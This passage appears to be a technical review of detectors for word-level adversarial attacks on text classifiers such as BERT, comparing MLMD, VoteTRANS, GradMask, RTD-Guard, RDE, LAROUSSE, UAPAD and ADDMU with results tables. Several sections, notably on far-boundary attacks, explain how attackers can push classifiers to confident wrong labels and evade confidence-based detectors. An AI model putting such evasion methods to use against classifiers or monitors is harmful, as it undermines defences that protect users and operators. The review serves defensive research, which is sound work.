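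On AG News with a BERT classifier, MLMD's F1 was 0.96 against PWWS, 0.99 against TextFooler, 0.95 against TextBugger and 0.94 against DeepWordBug. WDR, which Zhang and colleagues reran for comparison, scored within 0.02 of MLMD on the first three attacks but 0.90 on DeepWordBug's typos. MLMD can handle typos because it replaces the whole word. Like other detectors, it did worse on short texts. Against TextFooler on SST-2, it distinguished adversarial from clean texts with 83% to 90% accuracy, depending on the classifier.

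To test whether refilling helps, Zhang and colleagues ran a version that leaves the gaps empty. With BERT on AG News, detection accuracy fell by 2.2 to 4.5 percentage points, with the largest drop on DeepWordBug, so masking alone accounts for most of the accuracy. The choice of language model mattered most on short reviews. With BERT as the victim classifier on SST-2, detection accuracy was 84% when BERT refilled the gaps and 90% when RoBERTa did.

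Zhang and colleagues call MLMD agnostic to the attack, but they chose its threshold to maximise accuracy on labelled adversarial and clean texts. It therefore needs adversarial examples for tuning, if not for training. MLMD also relies on the attacker's words being unlikely in their context. The BAE attack fills masked positions with BERT's predictions, so its replacements may already lie in the region MLMD tries to return texts to. None of the four attacks used to test MLMD works this way.

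MLMD also runs the classifier three times per word, or about 645 times for an average IMDB review. *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2025) keeps the same procedure but uses gradients to choose which words to mask, instead of masking them all.

### Turning an attack into a detector

VoteTRANS takes its replacement words from an existing attack. The defender picks any attack in the TextAttack library, and VoteTRANS uses that attack's transformation to build variants and its constraints to discard unsuitable ones:

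1. It ranks the words of the incoming text by importance, using the chosen attack's own method.
2. For the first word, it generates every permitted replacement, such as all the WordNet synonyms if the chosen attack is PWWS.
3. It classifies each variant and takes a majority vote.
4. If the winning label differs from the original one, or if the vote is tied, it flags the text and stops. Otherwise it moves on to the next word.

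In the public transport example, the network still labels the text business when "project" is replaced with "plan" or "task". Replacing "radiocommunication" with either "radio" or "wireless" changes the label to science and technology, so VoteTRANS flags the text. VoteTRANS needs only the network's labels, because the importance ranking affects how fast it runs but not whether it flags a text.

The defender can add a second classifier to VoteTRANS, trained for the same task, whose votes count equally. VoteTRANS then partly tests whether the two classifiers agree, much like TREATED. If the victim classifier labels every variant "business" and the second classifier labels every variant "science and technology", the vote is tied and VoteTRANS flags the text, even though no replacement changed either classifier's label.

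Nguyen-Son and colleagues tested whether the chosen attack has to match the real one. The table shows F1 scores for detecting BAE attacks on DistilBERT, with RoBERTa as the second classifier. The researchers trained WDR on PWWS attacks on IMDB.

| Dataset | WDR | VoteTRANS using BAE | VoteTRANS using PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.880 | 0.977 | 0.963 |
| AG News | 0.810 | 0.858 | 0.853 |
| MR | 0.685 | 0.791 | 0.655 |

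Matching VoteTRANS's word replacements to the attack's hardly mattered on longer texts, but on the short MR reviews a mismatch lowered its F1 by 0.14 and put it below WDR. In another test, VoteTRANS used DeepWordBug's typos as replacements and still detected PWWS attacks on AG News with an F1 of 0.94, without a second classifier. CheckList, which changes only names, places and numbers, was the exception, with an F1 of 0.41 alone and 0.84 with RoBERTa as the second classifier.

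VoteTRANS also detected typos when it used the same typo attack, but sometimes with many false positives. With RoBERTa as a supporting model, it caught 98% of adversarial texts from one keyboard-typo attack on AG News, but its F1 of 0.80 implies that it also flagged about 46% of clean texts.

Early stopping saves some computation. With PWWS and two classifiers, an AG News article took 216 classifier runs on average, compared with about 910 without early stopping or the attack's constraints. Checking only the most important 12% of words took 32 runs but lowered F1 from 0.965 to 0.939.

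Some errors occur because the clean text is fragile and the adversarial text is stable, the reverse of the shared hypothesis. DistilBERT correctly labelled the MR review "your children will be occupied for 72 minute" negative, but 29 of 39 one-word replacements flipped the label. After an attack changed the text slightly, only one of 42 replacements flipped it. Such fragile originals accounted for 41% of the errors that Nguyen-Son and colleagues analysed on short reviews.

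VoteTRANS still assumes that attacks change individual words. It changes one word at a time, so it suits attacks that a single replacement can undo. Nguyen-Son and colleagues exclude attacks that rewrite whole sentences.

### Choosing words by gradient

Instead of trying every word, a defender can estimate which words matter and mask only those. Moon, Joty and Chi (2022), in *GradMask*, do this with a gradient calculation. For each token they compute how sharply the classifier's loss changes as the token's vector moves, with the predicted label c standing in for the correct one:

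importance of token t = ‖ gradient of L(x, c) with respect to the vector of t ‖

GradMask masks the one to three most important tokens, giving a masked text m, and scores the text by the squared change in confidence:

w = (f(x)_c − f(m)_c)²

It flags the text if w exceeds a threshold. This takes only two runs of the classifier and one gradient calculation, but the defender needs access to the classifier's parameters.

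Moon and colleagues partly wanted to avoid FGWS's assumption that attackers use rare words. They restricted classifiers to the most frequent 10% of their vocabulary and attacked them with PWWS. DistilBERT's accuracy on IMDB and AG News still fell from above 90% to between 10% and 16%, so an attacker can succeed with common words.

On IMDB with RoBERTa, GradMask's AUC was between 0.95 and 0.96 for each of four attacks, while FGWS's ranged from 0.67 on BAE to 0.91 on PWWS. On SST-2, GradMask's AUC was only 0.78 to 0.85. It did worst where a single word decides the answer. Its AUC was 0.61 on WinoGrande, a set of puzzles in which changing one or two words changes what a pronoun refers to. In a smaller test on misspelt AG News articles, its AUC was 0.86 with RoBERTa and 0.76 with DistilBERT.

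Moon and colleagues also tried an exhaustive search, masking each word in turn and keeping the largest change in confidence. This made a much worse detector than GradMask, with an AUC of 0.62 compared with 0.96 on 100 pairs of IMDB texts, even though it should find the most influential word more reliably than gradients do. A good detector has to find words that matter in adversarial texts but not in clean ones, and the exhaustive search found the most influential word in clean texts too. On clean AG News articles, the average squared change was 0.41 with the exhaustive search and about 0.03 with GradMask.

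GradMask often missed the altered words. With DistilBERT, the five tokens it ranked highest included 48% of the altered tokens on IMDB and 32% on AG News. With RoBERTa, the figures were 72% and 49%. Its AUC on IMDB was still high, which fits the idea that a detector only needs to undo part of an attack.

Squaring the change in confidence raised AUC on IMDB from 0.71 to 0.95. The gain must come from texts where masking raised confidence in the predicted label. These texts get the lowest scores without squaring, which makes a rise count as much as an equal fall. Moon and colleagues say that squaring makes large changes more distinctive, but this can't explain the gain, because AUC depends only on how a detector ranks the texts and squaring doesn't alter the ranking of positive numbers.

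GradMask needs no adversarial examples for training and works without assuming that attackers use rare words or synonyms. It does rely on the attacker changing a few words to which the classifier reacts strongly. The published results mask one word for some attacks and three for others on the same classifier and dataset, a choice a defender can't make without knowing the attack. In most of the comparisons Moon and colleagues report, however, AUC differed by less than 0.01 between one, two and three masks.

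### RTD-Guard, step by step

An attacker ranks words by how much they support the correct label, but a defender sees only the label the attack produced, so the defender's ranking can pick out different words. Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem in RTD-Guard by looking for signs of replacement without using the classifier.

RTD-Guard uses the discriminator from ELECTRA, a language model that Google released in 2020, and does not train it further. ELECTRA's training involves two networks. A generator masks about 15% of the tokens in a text and fills the gaps with plausible alternatives. The discriminator then estimates, for every token, the probability that the generator replaced it. Training penalises the discriminator by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer.

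Zhu and colleagues give the example of an AG News item headed "E-mail scam targets police chief". It reports a warning from Wiltshire Police after "its fraud squad chief was targeted". A BERT classifier put it under science and technology with a confidence of 0.97. An attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter", and the classifier chose world news with a confidence of 0.54. RTD-Guard then proceeds in four steps:

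1. The discriminator gives each token a replacement probability. It works with pieces of words, so it splits "leiter" in two.
2. RTD-Guard masks the tokens with the highest probabilities, five by default. The published example shows only four masks. They cover "hoax", "battalion" and the first piece of "leiter", as well as "chief" in the headline, which the attacker had not changed.
3. It runs the classifier on the incoming text and on the masked text. With the masks in place, confidence in science and technology is 0.96, so confidence in world news is at most 0.04.
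4. The score is the squared change in confidence in the label of the incoming text, here at least (0.54 − 0.04)² = 0.25. This exceeds the threshold of 0.09, so RTD-Guard flags the text.

A threshold of 0.09 corresponds to a change in confidence of 0.3 in either direction. Suppose RTD-Guard examined the original item, and masking five tokens lowered confidence in the "science and technology" label from 0.97 to 0.90 (the 0.90 is invented). The score would be 0.07² ≈ 0.005, and the text would pass.

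Another published example is better evidence that undoing part of an attack is enough to restore the original label. The attack changed eleven words in an item about an Olympic cycling race, turning "road cycling" into "routing bicycles" and "medal" into "decorating". The classifier's label changed from sports to science and technology, with a confidence of 0.63. RTD-Guard masked only five of the eleven changed words, and confidence in sports returned to 0.98.

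RTD-Guard's AUC was between 0.965 and 0.989 across three datasets and four word-level attacks. One of the attacks was TFAdjusted, the stricter version of TextFooler, so the detector does not depend on phrases as clumsy as "sappy motorbike".

### Which words to mask, and how many

RTD-Guard's masks are blunt, and a more careful repair might be expected to work better. Zhu and colleagues compared masking with three alternatives: replacing the chosen tokens with a marker for "unknown word", deleting them, and filling the gaps with the generator's best guesses. These are the AUCs on AG News:

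| Treatment of the chosen tokens | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | 0.984 | 0.983 | 0.978 | 0.975 |
| Unknown-word marker | 0.980 | 0.977 | 0.973 | 0.963 |
| Delete | 0.976 | 0.974 | 0.965 | 0.965 |
| Refill | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.967 | 0.972 |

The differences are small, and refilling never beats masking. This seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding that refilling improved MLMD. The results probably differ because MLMD masks every word in turn, including those that carry the meaning of a clean text, and refilling limits the damage. RTD-Guard seldom masks such words, so refilling has less damage to limit.

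This experiment kept the words the same and changed only their treatment, so it shows that the treatment matters little. Zhu and colleagues conclude that finding the right words matters most, but the experiment did not compare different choices of words.

In Zhu and colleagues' comparison, GradMask's F1 fell as the number of masks grew, mainly because it flagged more clean texts, while RTD-Guard's F1 held steady or improved. They explain that gradients pick out the words that most influence the current prediction. In an adversarial text these include the attacker's substitutes, but in a clean review they are words like "superb", and masking several of them removes the opinion. RTD-Guard's discriminator picks words that fit their context badly. In clean text these tend to be proper names, rare terms and connecting words, so masking more of them does little harm. Moon and colleagues saw no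 such decline for GradMask on IMDB with up to three masks, so gradient-based selection probably becomes harmful only with more masks than that.

Zhu and colleagues do not report a comparison with five random masks, which would show how much the discriminator adds. Random masking would be a strong baseline, since TextDefense detected attacks well with only two random deletions, although it used a different score and different data.

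The discriminator's quality affects how many adversarial texts are caught. Zhu and colleagues tried three sizes of ELECTRA, with 14 million, 110 million and 335 million parameters. At a false positive rate of 10% on AG News, the smallest caught 96.1% of TextFooler's texts and 90.9% of BAE's, while the largest caught 97.5% and 98.1%. BAE's replacements fit their context better, so recognising them probably takes a stronger language model. They also resemble ELECTRA's training data, because ELECTRA's generator and BAE both fill gaps with a masked language model's predictions. This may explain why RTD-Guard detects BAE's texts well and FGWS, which looks for rare words, does not.

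### Words that do not look replaced

RTD-Guard needs no access to the classifier's parameters, but it assumes that the attacker's words fit their context worse than the rest of the text. Zhu and colleagues tested only word-level attacks. They left out misspellings because spelling checkers often catch them, and sentence-level attacks because these succeed less often and preserve meaning poorly.

The discriminator might still flag misspellings. But an unfamiliar string can break into several tokens, as "leiter" did, so five masks may cover only two or three misspelt words. In a fluent paraphrase, RTD-Guard would still mask five tokens, but they would not be especially likely to be the ones that mislead the classifier.

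Zhu and colleagues tested only English text, and they warn that the detector may fail on other languages, or on text that mixes languages, without a discriminator that matches the language of the text.

Zhu and colleagues also did not test the short film reviews on which WDR, MLMD, VoteTRANS and GradMask all did worse. The median length in their three test datasets was 44 words for AG News, 152 for Yelp and 161 for IMDB. Five masks hide about 3% of an IMDB review of median length but a quarter of a 20-word review, and they could hide every word of a clean review as short as "Perfect performance by the actor".

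## Detectors based on density and uncertainty, and the problem of confident adversarial examples

RTD-Guard looks for individual words that do not fit their context. Other detectors assess the whole text by measuring how improbable it is as English, how confident the classifier is in its label, or how far the classifier's internal representation of the text lies from those of ordinary texts. Most of them run the classifier only once or twice, and several need no adversarial examples, even for tuning. But many depend on low confidence, which reveals an attack only if the attacker stops as soon as the label flips.

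### Perplexity

A language model such as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, estimates the probability of each word given the words before it. Perplexity combines these estimates into one number for a text of n words:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(wᵢ | earlier words) )

Less predictable text has higher perplexity. A four-word text whose words have probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1 has a perplexity of 5.6. If an attacker replaces the last word with one whose probability is 0.001, perplexity rises to 17.8. But in a 40-word text, the same replacement raises perplexity by only 12%, and unaltered texts can easily differ from one another by more than that.

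Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022) used perplexity as a baseline for their own detector in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. Against TextFooler attacks on BERT, perplexity had an AUC of 0.91 on AG News but only 0.77 on IMDB. Against BAE, which uses a language model to choose its words, the AUC fell to 0.73 on AG News and 0.67 on IMDB. Against a typo attack on IMDB, it was 0.55, close to chance.

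Perplexity also does not depend on the classifier. A reviewer who writes in slang or makes typing errors can produce a text as improbable as an attacker's, even if the classifier labels it correctly and confidently.

### Confidence and feature density

The simplest detector flags a text when the classifier's confidence in its predicted label is low. This confidence is the maximum softmax probability, the highest of the probabilities that the softmax function computes from the classifier's raw scores. The detector would probably catch the text about the "impertinent odoriferous" romantic comedy, which the classifier labelled negative with 56.3% confidence, but it would miss "Spotless performance by the actor", which got the wrong label with 100% confidence.

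Density detectors look one step earlier, at the features that the network passes to its final scoring layer. In BERT these are a list of 768 numbers. The detector fits a Gaussian, the multidimensional version of a bell curve, to the features of the training texts with each label. It then measures how far a new text lies from the centre of the curve for its predicted label:

d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

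Here d is the Mahalanobis distance, z is the new text's feature vector, μ is the mean of the training texts' feature vectors, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together.

For example, suppose two uncorrelated features have means of 10 and 5 among the positive training texts, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.1. A new text that scores 12 on the first and 5.5 on the second is one standard deviation from the first mean and five from the second, so d² = 1² + 5² = 26. The second feature contributes 25 of the 26, although its raw difference is smaller.

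With hundreds of features, this sensitivity becomes a problem. Yoo and colleagues found that some combinations of features have variances of only around 10⁻¹² among training texts. An error of 0.001 in the estimated mean of such a combination would add 0.001² / 10⁻¹², or one million, to d².

### RDE

Yoo and colleagues designed their detector, RDE (robust density estimation), to make the Gaussian more reliable:

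1. Kernel PCA replaces the 768 features with 100 new ones, non-linear combinations that capture most of the variation among 8,000 training texts. This removes the combinations that hardly vary.
2. For each label, a method called minimum covariance determinant finds the subset of training texts that forms the tightest cluster. By default the subset contains slightly more than half of the texts. RDE estimates the mean and covariance from these texts alone, so that outliers do not distort them.
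3. RDE computes the density of an incoming text's features under the Gaussian for its predicted label, and flags the text if the density is low.

The table gives AUCs for TextFooler attacks on BERT.

| Detector | IMDB | AG News | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.769 | 0.910 | 0.731 |
| FGWS | 0.871 | 0.842 | 0.736 |
| Plain Gaussian | 0.945 | 0.935 | 0.798 |
| With kernel PCA | 0.968 | 0.971 | 0.863 |
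| RDE (both steps) | 0.977 | 0.969 | 0.877 |

Kernel PCA accounts for most of the improvement. RDE had the highest AUC in 29 of 30 combinations of dataset, attack and classifier. It also did well on attacks that FGWS detects less reliably. Against TFAdjusted on IMDB, RDE's AUC was 0.987, compared with 0.784 for FGWS, which did worse because the stricter attack relies less on rare words. Against typos, RDE's AUC was about 0.91 on both IMDB and AG News.

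RDE comes closer than most detectors to being attack-agnostic in all three senses. It trains only on clean texts and does not assume that the attacker misspells or replaces words. An operator can set its threshold by choosing an acceptable false positive rate on clean texts. Yoo and colleagues examined its two main settings on TextFooler examples, but they used a fixed value for one and the algorithm's default for the other. Results varied little across a wide range of values.

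These tests favour RDE in two ways. Yoo and colleagues discarded attacks that failed to flip the label, and they did not compare RDE with plain softmax confidence. When they added the failed attacks back as texts to be detected, RDE's AUC fell sharply for BAE and TFAdjusted, two attacks that often fail. Part of this drop is unavoidable because some failed attempts are almost identical to clean texts.

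### Distances to neighbours

Other detectors measure distances to particular training texts and do not fit a curve. Liu, Dras and Zhang (2022), in *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples Based on Distributional Characteristics of Data Representations*, adapted a measure from image classification called local intrinsic dimensionality, or LID. Let r₁ to r_k be the distances from a text to its k nearest neighbours, in increasing order. Then

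LID = −1 / [ (1/k) × Σ log(rᵢ / r_k) ]

With three neighbours at distances of 1, 2 and 4, LID is 1.4, and with distances of 3, 3.5 and 4, it is 7.1. LID is high when the nearest neighbours are almost as far away as the more distant ones, which suggests that the text lies outside any tight cluster. Liu and colleagues computed one LID value for each of BERT's 12 layers and trained a classifier to recognise adversarial texts from these 12 values.

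Their other detector, MDRE, measures the distance from a text to the nearest training text with the same predicted label. It computes this distance using the representations of several language models and trains a classifier on the distances. Liu and colleagues reasoned that an adversarial text has moved from the region of its true label into another label's region, so it should lie unusually far from the texts that belong there.

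Both detectors need adversarial examples for training. This may matter especially for LID, because Yin, Li and colleagues (2022), who were looking for a detector that did not train on attacks, found in *ADDMU* that LID worked poorly for text.

### LAROUSSE

A detector can also measure how central a text is without assuming any particular shape for the data. Colombo, Picot and colleagues (2023) did this in *Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors* with LAROUSSE, which uses a statistic called halfspace-mass depth. LAROUSSE repeatedly cuts the feature space in two at random and checks whether the new text usually falls on the side with more training texts.

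For each label, LAROUSSE prepares 10,000 cuts from the training texts:

1. It draws 32 training texts at random and picks a random direction in the feature space.
2. It projects the 32 texts onto that direction, which gives each text a position on a line.
3. It places a cut at a random point in the middle half of their range and records the share of texts on each side.

Suppose the 32 positions run from 2 to 10. The cut then falls between 4 and 8. If it falls at 5, with 4 texts below it and 28 above, a new text at position 9 scores 28/32 = 0.875 and one at position 3 scores 4/32 = 0.125. LAROUSSE averages a text's scores over all 10,000 cuts for its predicted label and flags the text if the average is low.

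A text at position 900 would also score 0.875 on this cut, since only the side of the cut it falls on matters. One feature with a tiny variance therefore cannot dominate the result as it can with Mahalanobis distance, and LAROUSSE doesn't need to invert a covariance matrix. The score also changes in steps, which blocks attackers who follow its gradient but not searches like TextFooler's, which try words and check the results.

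On Colombo and colleagues' STAKEOUT benchmark, which covers nine attacks and three datasets, LAROUSSE had an average AUC of 0.920 with BERT, compared with 0.888 for a Gaussian fitted to the same features. When set to catch 90% of adversarial texts, LAROUSSE also flagged 32% of clean ones, and the Gaussian flagged 50%. A Gaussian fitted to the classifier's raw scores also flagged only 32%, although its AUC of 0.901 was lower than LAROUSSE's.

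Colombo and colleagues credit their Gaussian baseline to Yoo and colleagues, but it omits the kernel PCA and robust covariance estimate used in RDE, Yoo and colleagues' full method. In Yoo and colleagues' tests, those two steps raised AUC by about as much as LAROUSSE's lead over the baseline here, so the comparison does not establish that LAROUSSE is better than RDE.

### UAPAD

Density detectors need the classifier's training texts, which a company may be unable to share. *On the Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Efficient Data-free Adversarial Detection* (Gao, Dou and colleagues, 2023) introduces UAPAD, a detector that works without them. UAPAD relies on a universal adversarial perturbation, a single vector that changes the classifier's label for most texts when added to their word vectors. Unlike the trigger phrases that DARCY guards against, this vector does not correspond to real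 words, so only someone with access to the classifier's internals can apply it.

As a substitute for training data, the defender takes texts from an unrelated dataset and adjusts their word vectors until the classifier is more than 85% confident about each one. The defender then starts with a random vector δ and follows the gradient to raise the classifier's loss on all of these texts at once, keeping δ at a fixed length. For each incoming text x, UAPAD runs the classifier on x and on x + 0.5δ, and flags the text if the two labels differ.

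The following numbers are invented. Suppose adding 0.5δ reduces the predicted label's lead in raw score by 2, and there are two labels.

| Text | Confidence | Lead before | Lead after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99% | 4.6 | 2.6 | Passes |
| Adversarial, stopped at the flip | 60% | 0.4 | −1.6 | Flagged |
| Adversarial, continued | 95% | 2.9 | 0.9 | Passes |

Against TextFooler, UAPAD classified texts as clean or adversarial with 84% accuracy on SST-2 and IMDB and 96% on AG News. RDE's accuracy was 78% on SST-2, 83% on IMDB and 85% on AG News. When Gao and colleagues included failed attacks, UAPAD's accuracy fell to between 78% and 89%. They used no adversarial examples to build UAPAD and did not search for a better multiplier than 0.5, so it also comes close to being "attack-agnostic" in all three senses.

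Gao and colleagues state that UAPAD assumes adversarial texts lie closer to the decision boundary than clean ones. Applying a perturbation of fixed size measures that distance almost directly. They did not test UAPAD on attacks that continue after the predicted label first changes.

### Attacks that continue past the boundary

Yin and colleagues suspected that several leading detectors were responding to how close a text was to the decision boundary rather than to whether it was adversarial. Starting with RDE, they measured the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely labels for each adversarial text. The average gap was small for the texts that RDE caught and large for those it missed.

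Confidence alone does about as well as these detectors against ordinary attacks, as would be expected if they mostly measure confidence. In 16 tests on BERT, across four datasets and four attacks, maximum softmax probability had a higher AUC than RDE in 11. Yin and colleagues suggest that density detectors that fit each label separately may only be approximating the softmax probabilities. A text near the boundary between two labels lies far from the centre of both, so it has low density and low confidence.

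Softmax's 11 wins may slightly overstate its advantage over RDE. It won all four tests on Yelp, where Yin and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.896 for RDE against TextFooler. Yoo and colleagues had reported 0.964 for the same dataset, attack and type of classifier. On SST-2 and AG News, the two teams' figures for RDE agree to within about 0.01. Softmax still won seven of the 12 tests on datasets other than Yelp.

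Density does help to recognise off-topic text. *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* (2026) treats AG News articles as normal and tests how well methods distinguish them from texts in four other datasets. Methods based on density or similarity to known examples did best, ahead of softmax probability. A likely reason is that off-topic text can be unlike any training text while the classifier remains confident, whereas an attack that has only just succeeded leaves the text between two familiar groups.

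To remove the shortcut, Yin and colleagues tested detectors on far-boundary examples, which the classifier mislabels with high confidence. They added one condition to the attacker's goal:

p(wrong label | x′) ≥ ε

They set ε to 0.9 for SST-2, Yelp and AG News, and to 0.7 for SNLI, a three-label task of judging whether one sentence implies another. These values made the average confidence on adversarial texts about equal to that on clean ones. In one example, a classifier was 100% confident about a post saying that "the Steelers still rock". An ordinary attack changed "rock" to "trembles", and the classifier chose a wrong label with 57% confidence. The continued attack also changed "still" to "again", which raised confidence in the wrong label to 95%.

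Continuing the attack takes few extra queries and lowers its success rate little or not at all. On SST-2, TextFooler's average number of queries rose from 95 to 108, while its success rate stayed at about 95%. On AG News, the average rose from 334 to 366 and the success rate fell from 81% to 77%.

The next table shows how the detectors performed against TextFooler attacks on SST-2. Yin and colleagues' baseline, DIST, compares a text's average distance to training texts that have the predicted label with its average distance to those that have the nearest other label. F1 is measured at a 10% false positive rate, with equal numbers of clean and adversarial texts.

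| Detector | F1, ordinary | F1, far-boundary | AUC, ordinary | AUC, far-boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.442 | 0.552 | 0.724 | 0.806 |
| FGWS | 0.728 | 0.720 | 0.765 | 0.779 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.736 | 0.442 | 0.880 | 0.819 |
| DIST | 0.734 | 0.263 | 0.879 | 0.816 |
| RDE | 0.728 | 0.450 | 0.865 | 0.815 |

The three detectors that depend on confidence or features lost much of their F1. FGWS and the perplexity detector do not rely on the text being near the decision boundary. FGWS hardly changed, and the perplexity detector improved, probably because the continued attack makes more changes and so produces stranger text.

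The effect varied. On Yelp, far-boundary TextFooler examples cut RDE's F1 from 0.792 to 0.446, but far-boundary BAE examples left it at about 0.75. Softmax confidence also detected those BAE examples as well as it detected ordinary ones. The Yelp classifier is probably so confident about most clean reviews that 90% confidence is still unusually low. If so, an attacker would have to push confidence above 90% to match clean reviews.

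### How bad is the damage?

Yin and colleagues describe existing detectors as performing "worse than random guess" on far-boundary examples. This is wrong. They compare the F1 scores with 0.5, which is what a detector would get by flagging half of all texts at random. But they set every detector's threshold to flag at most 10% of clean texts. A random detector that flags 10% of clean texts also catches 10% of adversarial ones. With 100 of each, its F1 is

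2 × 10 / (2 × 10 + 10 + 90) ≈ 0.17

RDE's 0.450 is well above that, and its AUC of 0.815 is far above the 0.5 of a random ranking. The lowest F1 for any detector in Yin and colleagues' tests on BERT is 0.170, for softmax confidence on far-boundary typos in SNLI. That result is no better than chance at the chosen threshold, though the AUC was 0.645.

The loss is still serious, since RDE caught 63% of the ordinary TextFooler examples on SST-2 but only 32% of the far-boundary ones. Much of this drop does not show up in AUC. As an extreme example, suppose a classifier has less than 90% confidence on 12 out of 100 clean texts and more than 99% on the other 88, and that every adversarial text has a confidence of 95%. A detector that looks for low confidence ranks each adversarial text as more suspicious than 88 of the clean ones, so its AUC is 0.88. But if the operator allows only ten false alarms,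 the detector reaches that limit on the clean texts below 90% and catches no attacks.

The same difference between measures explains most of an apparent disagreement about RDE. Yoo and colleagues tested RDE on IMDB against attacks that continue to 90% confidence, and found that its AUC fell by 0.03 to 0.05. Yin and colleagues write that the problem is more severe, but their own figures for TextFooler show RDE's AUC falling by 0.01 to 0.07, depending on the dataset. The damage looks worse in their paper mainly because they also report results at a fixed false positive rate, which is closer to what an operator would experience.

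Yoo and colleagues proposed a partial fix. They briefly retrained the classifier to be as uncertain as possible about 80 adversarial examples from ordinary attacks, which moves such texts away from the centre of each label's cluster. This recovered between a third and a half of the lost AUC in most cases, but it requires adversarial examples, which RDE otherwise does not need.

### ADDMU

Yin and colleagues' detector, ADDMU, is based on the idea that a classifier can label a text confidently and still be unreliable on it. Small disturbances should reveal this unreliability, and ADDMU applies them separately to the classifier and to the text.

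To disturb the classifier, it uses dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them. Normally developers disable dropout once training is over. ADDMU leaves it on, runs the text through the classifier ten times with 20% of the units switched off, and measures how much the probabilities vary. This is the model uncertainty:

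MU = average over labels of the variance of the label's probability

If the predicted label's probability is 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70 over three runs, the variance is 0.012. If the probability is 0.99, 0.98 and 0.99, the variance is about 0.00002.

To disturb the text, ADDMU makes 100 copies and masks random words in each. It masks 10% of the words in 25 of the copies, and 20%, 30% and 40% in the other groups of 25. The data uncertainty is the average loss of confidence in the original label y:

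DU = average over copies of [ 1 − p(y | masked copy) ]

This part of ADDMU resembles detectors that delete or mask words, such as TextDefense and MLMD, but it hides many words at once. If an attack makes the model favour the wrong label by a large margin, hiding one changed word may not expose it, but hiding several is more likely to.

MU and DU have different scales, so ADDMU converts each into a p-value, the share of clean texts that score at least as high. It then combines the two with Fisher's method. If a text has p-values q_m and q_d, and the two measures are independent for clean texts, the combined p-value is

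q = q_m q_d × [ 1 − ln(q_m q_d) ]

Take a text that is more variable under dropout than all but 50 of 1,000 clean texts, and loses more confidence under masking than all but 20:

1. The p-values are q_m = 50/1,000 = 0.05 and q_d = 20/1,000 = 0.02.
2. Their product is 0.001. This is not itself a p-value, because multiplying two numbers below 1 gives a small result fairly often by luck.
3. The bracket corrects for this. It equals 1 − ln(0.001) = 7.9, so q is about 0.008.

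If the measures were independent, only about eight clean texts in 1,000 would look this suspicious. But they are probably correlated, since a text with an unclear verdict is likely to score high on both. If they always agreed, one clean text in 20 would have both p-values at or below 0.05, yet Fisher's method would combine two p-values of 0.05 into 0.017. The detector is still usable, because it ranks texts only by the product of the p-values, and the operator can set the threshold directly from clean texts.

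On SST-2 with TextFooler, ADDMU's F1 fell from 0.758 on ordinary examples to 0.722 on far-boundary ones, while its AUC barely changed, from 0.888 to 0.880. Its far-boundary F1 was well above RDE's 0.450 but almost the same as FGWS's 0.720. Against BAE, ADDMU's far-boundary F1 was 0.641 and FGWS's was 0.314.

These are ADDMU's F1 scores on all four datasets:

| Dataset | TextFooler, ordinary | TextFooler, far-boundary | BAE, ordinary | BAE, far-boundary |
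|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.758 | 0.722 | 0.589 | 0.641 |
| AG News | 0.949 | 0.940 | 0.935 | 0.859 |
| Yelp | 0.835 | 0.797 | 0.795 | 0.819 |
| SNLI | 0.770 | 0.658 | 0.610 | 0.484 |

Far-boundary attacks have little effect on ADDMU for the reviews, but on SNLI its score fell by more than 0.1 under both attacks, contrary to Yin and colleagues' conclusion that such attacks do not affect it. SNLI sentences average eight words, so masking even one or two can remove what the answer depends on. Some of ADDMU's misses elsewhere should not count against it, because human raters found that the true label had changed in many of the texts it failed to flag.

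The two kinds of disturbance, masking and dropout, contribute unequally. Against ordinary TextFooler attacks on AG News, masking alone had an F1 of 0.946, and adding dropout raised it by only 0.003. On SNLI, dropout alone had a higher F1 (0.744) than masking alone (0.703), and combining them gave 0.770.

ADDMU runs the classifier about 110 times per text, ten times with dropout and 100 with masking, compared with once for softmax confidence. The total may be closer to 200, because Yin and colleagues also averaged the model uncertainty over ten lightly masked copies of each text.

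ADDMU is also less independent of attacks than RDE. It doesn't train on adversarial examples, but Yin and colleagues chose the number of runs and the dropout and masking rates using 100 held-out texts that they had attacked. The best settings for RoBERTa differed from those for BERT, so a defender who follows this procedure needs some adversarial examples for every new classifier.

### Confidence and readable text

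Giving the wrong label a large lead also helps an attacker against TextDefense, which relies on deletions changing the classifier's confidence. Shen and colleagues tested this by making TextBugger, TextFooler and PWWS continue until the probability of the correct label fell below a target. The table shows averages across the three attacks. "Acceptable English" is the share of altered texts that an automatic grammar classifier accepted.

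| Target for the correct label | Attack success rate | Words altered | Acceptable English | TextDefense AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 82% | 20% | 44% | 0.908 |
| 0.10 | 76% | 22% | 37% | 0.833 |
| 0.05 | 68% | 24% | 33% | 0.748 |
| 0.02 | 55% | 27% | 26% | 0.645 |

Shen and colleagues call TextDefense "almost unusable" at the lowest target, but argue that such texts are so heavily altered that they no longer count as adversarial examples. The argument is most convincing for TextBugger, which had to change 41% of the words and succeeded on only 30% of its attempts. It is less convincing for PWWS, which at the same target changed 16% of the words, succeeded 57% of the time and left TextDefense with an AUC of 0.671.

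Yin and colleagues, by contrast, found little difference in quality between ordinary and far-boundary examples. They asked people to rate how well altered texts kept their original meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5. For SST-2, the average was 3.96 for ordinary examples and 3.90 for far-boundary ones. For Yelp, it was 4.11 and 4.08. An automatic checker found only slightly more grammatical errors in the far-boundary texts.

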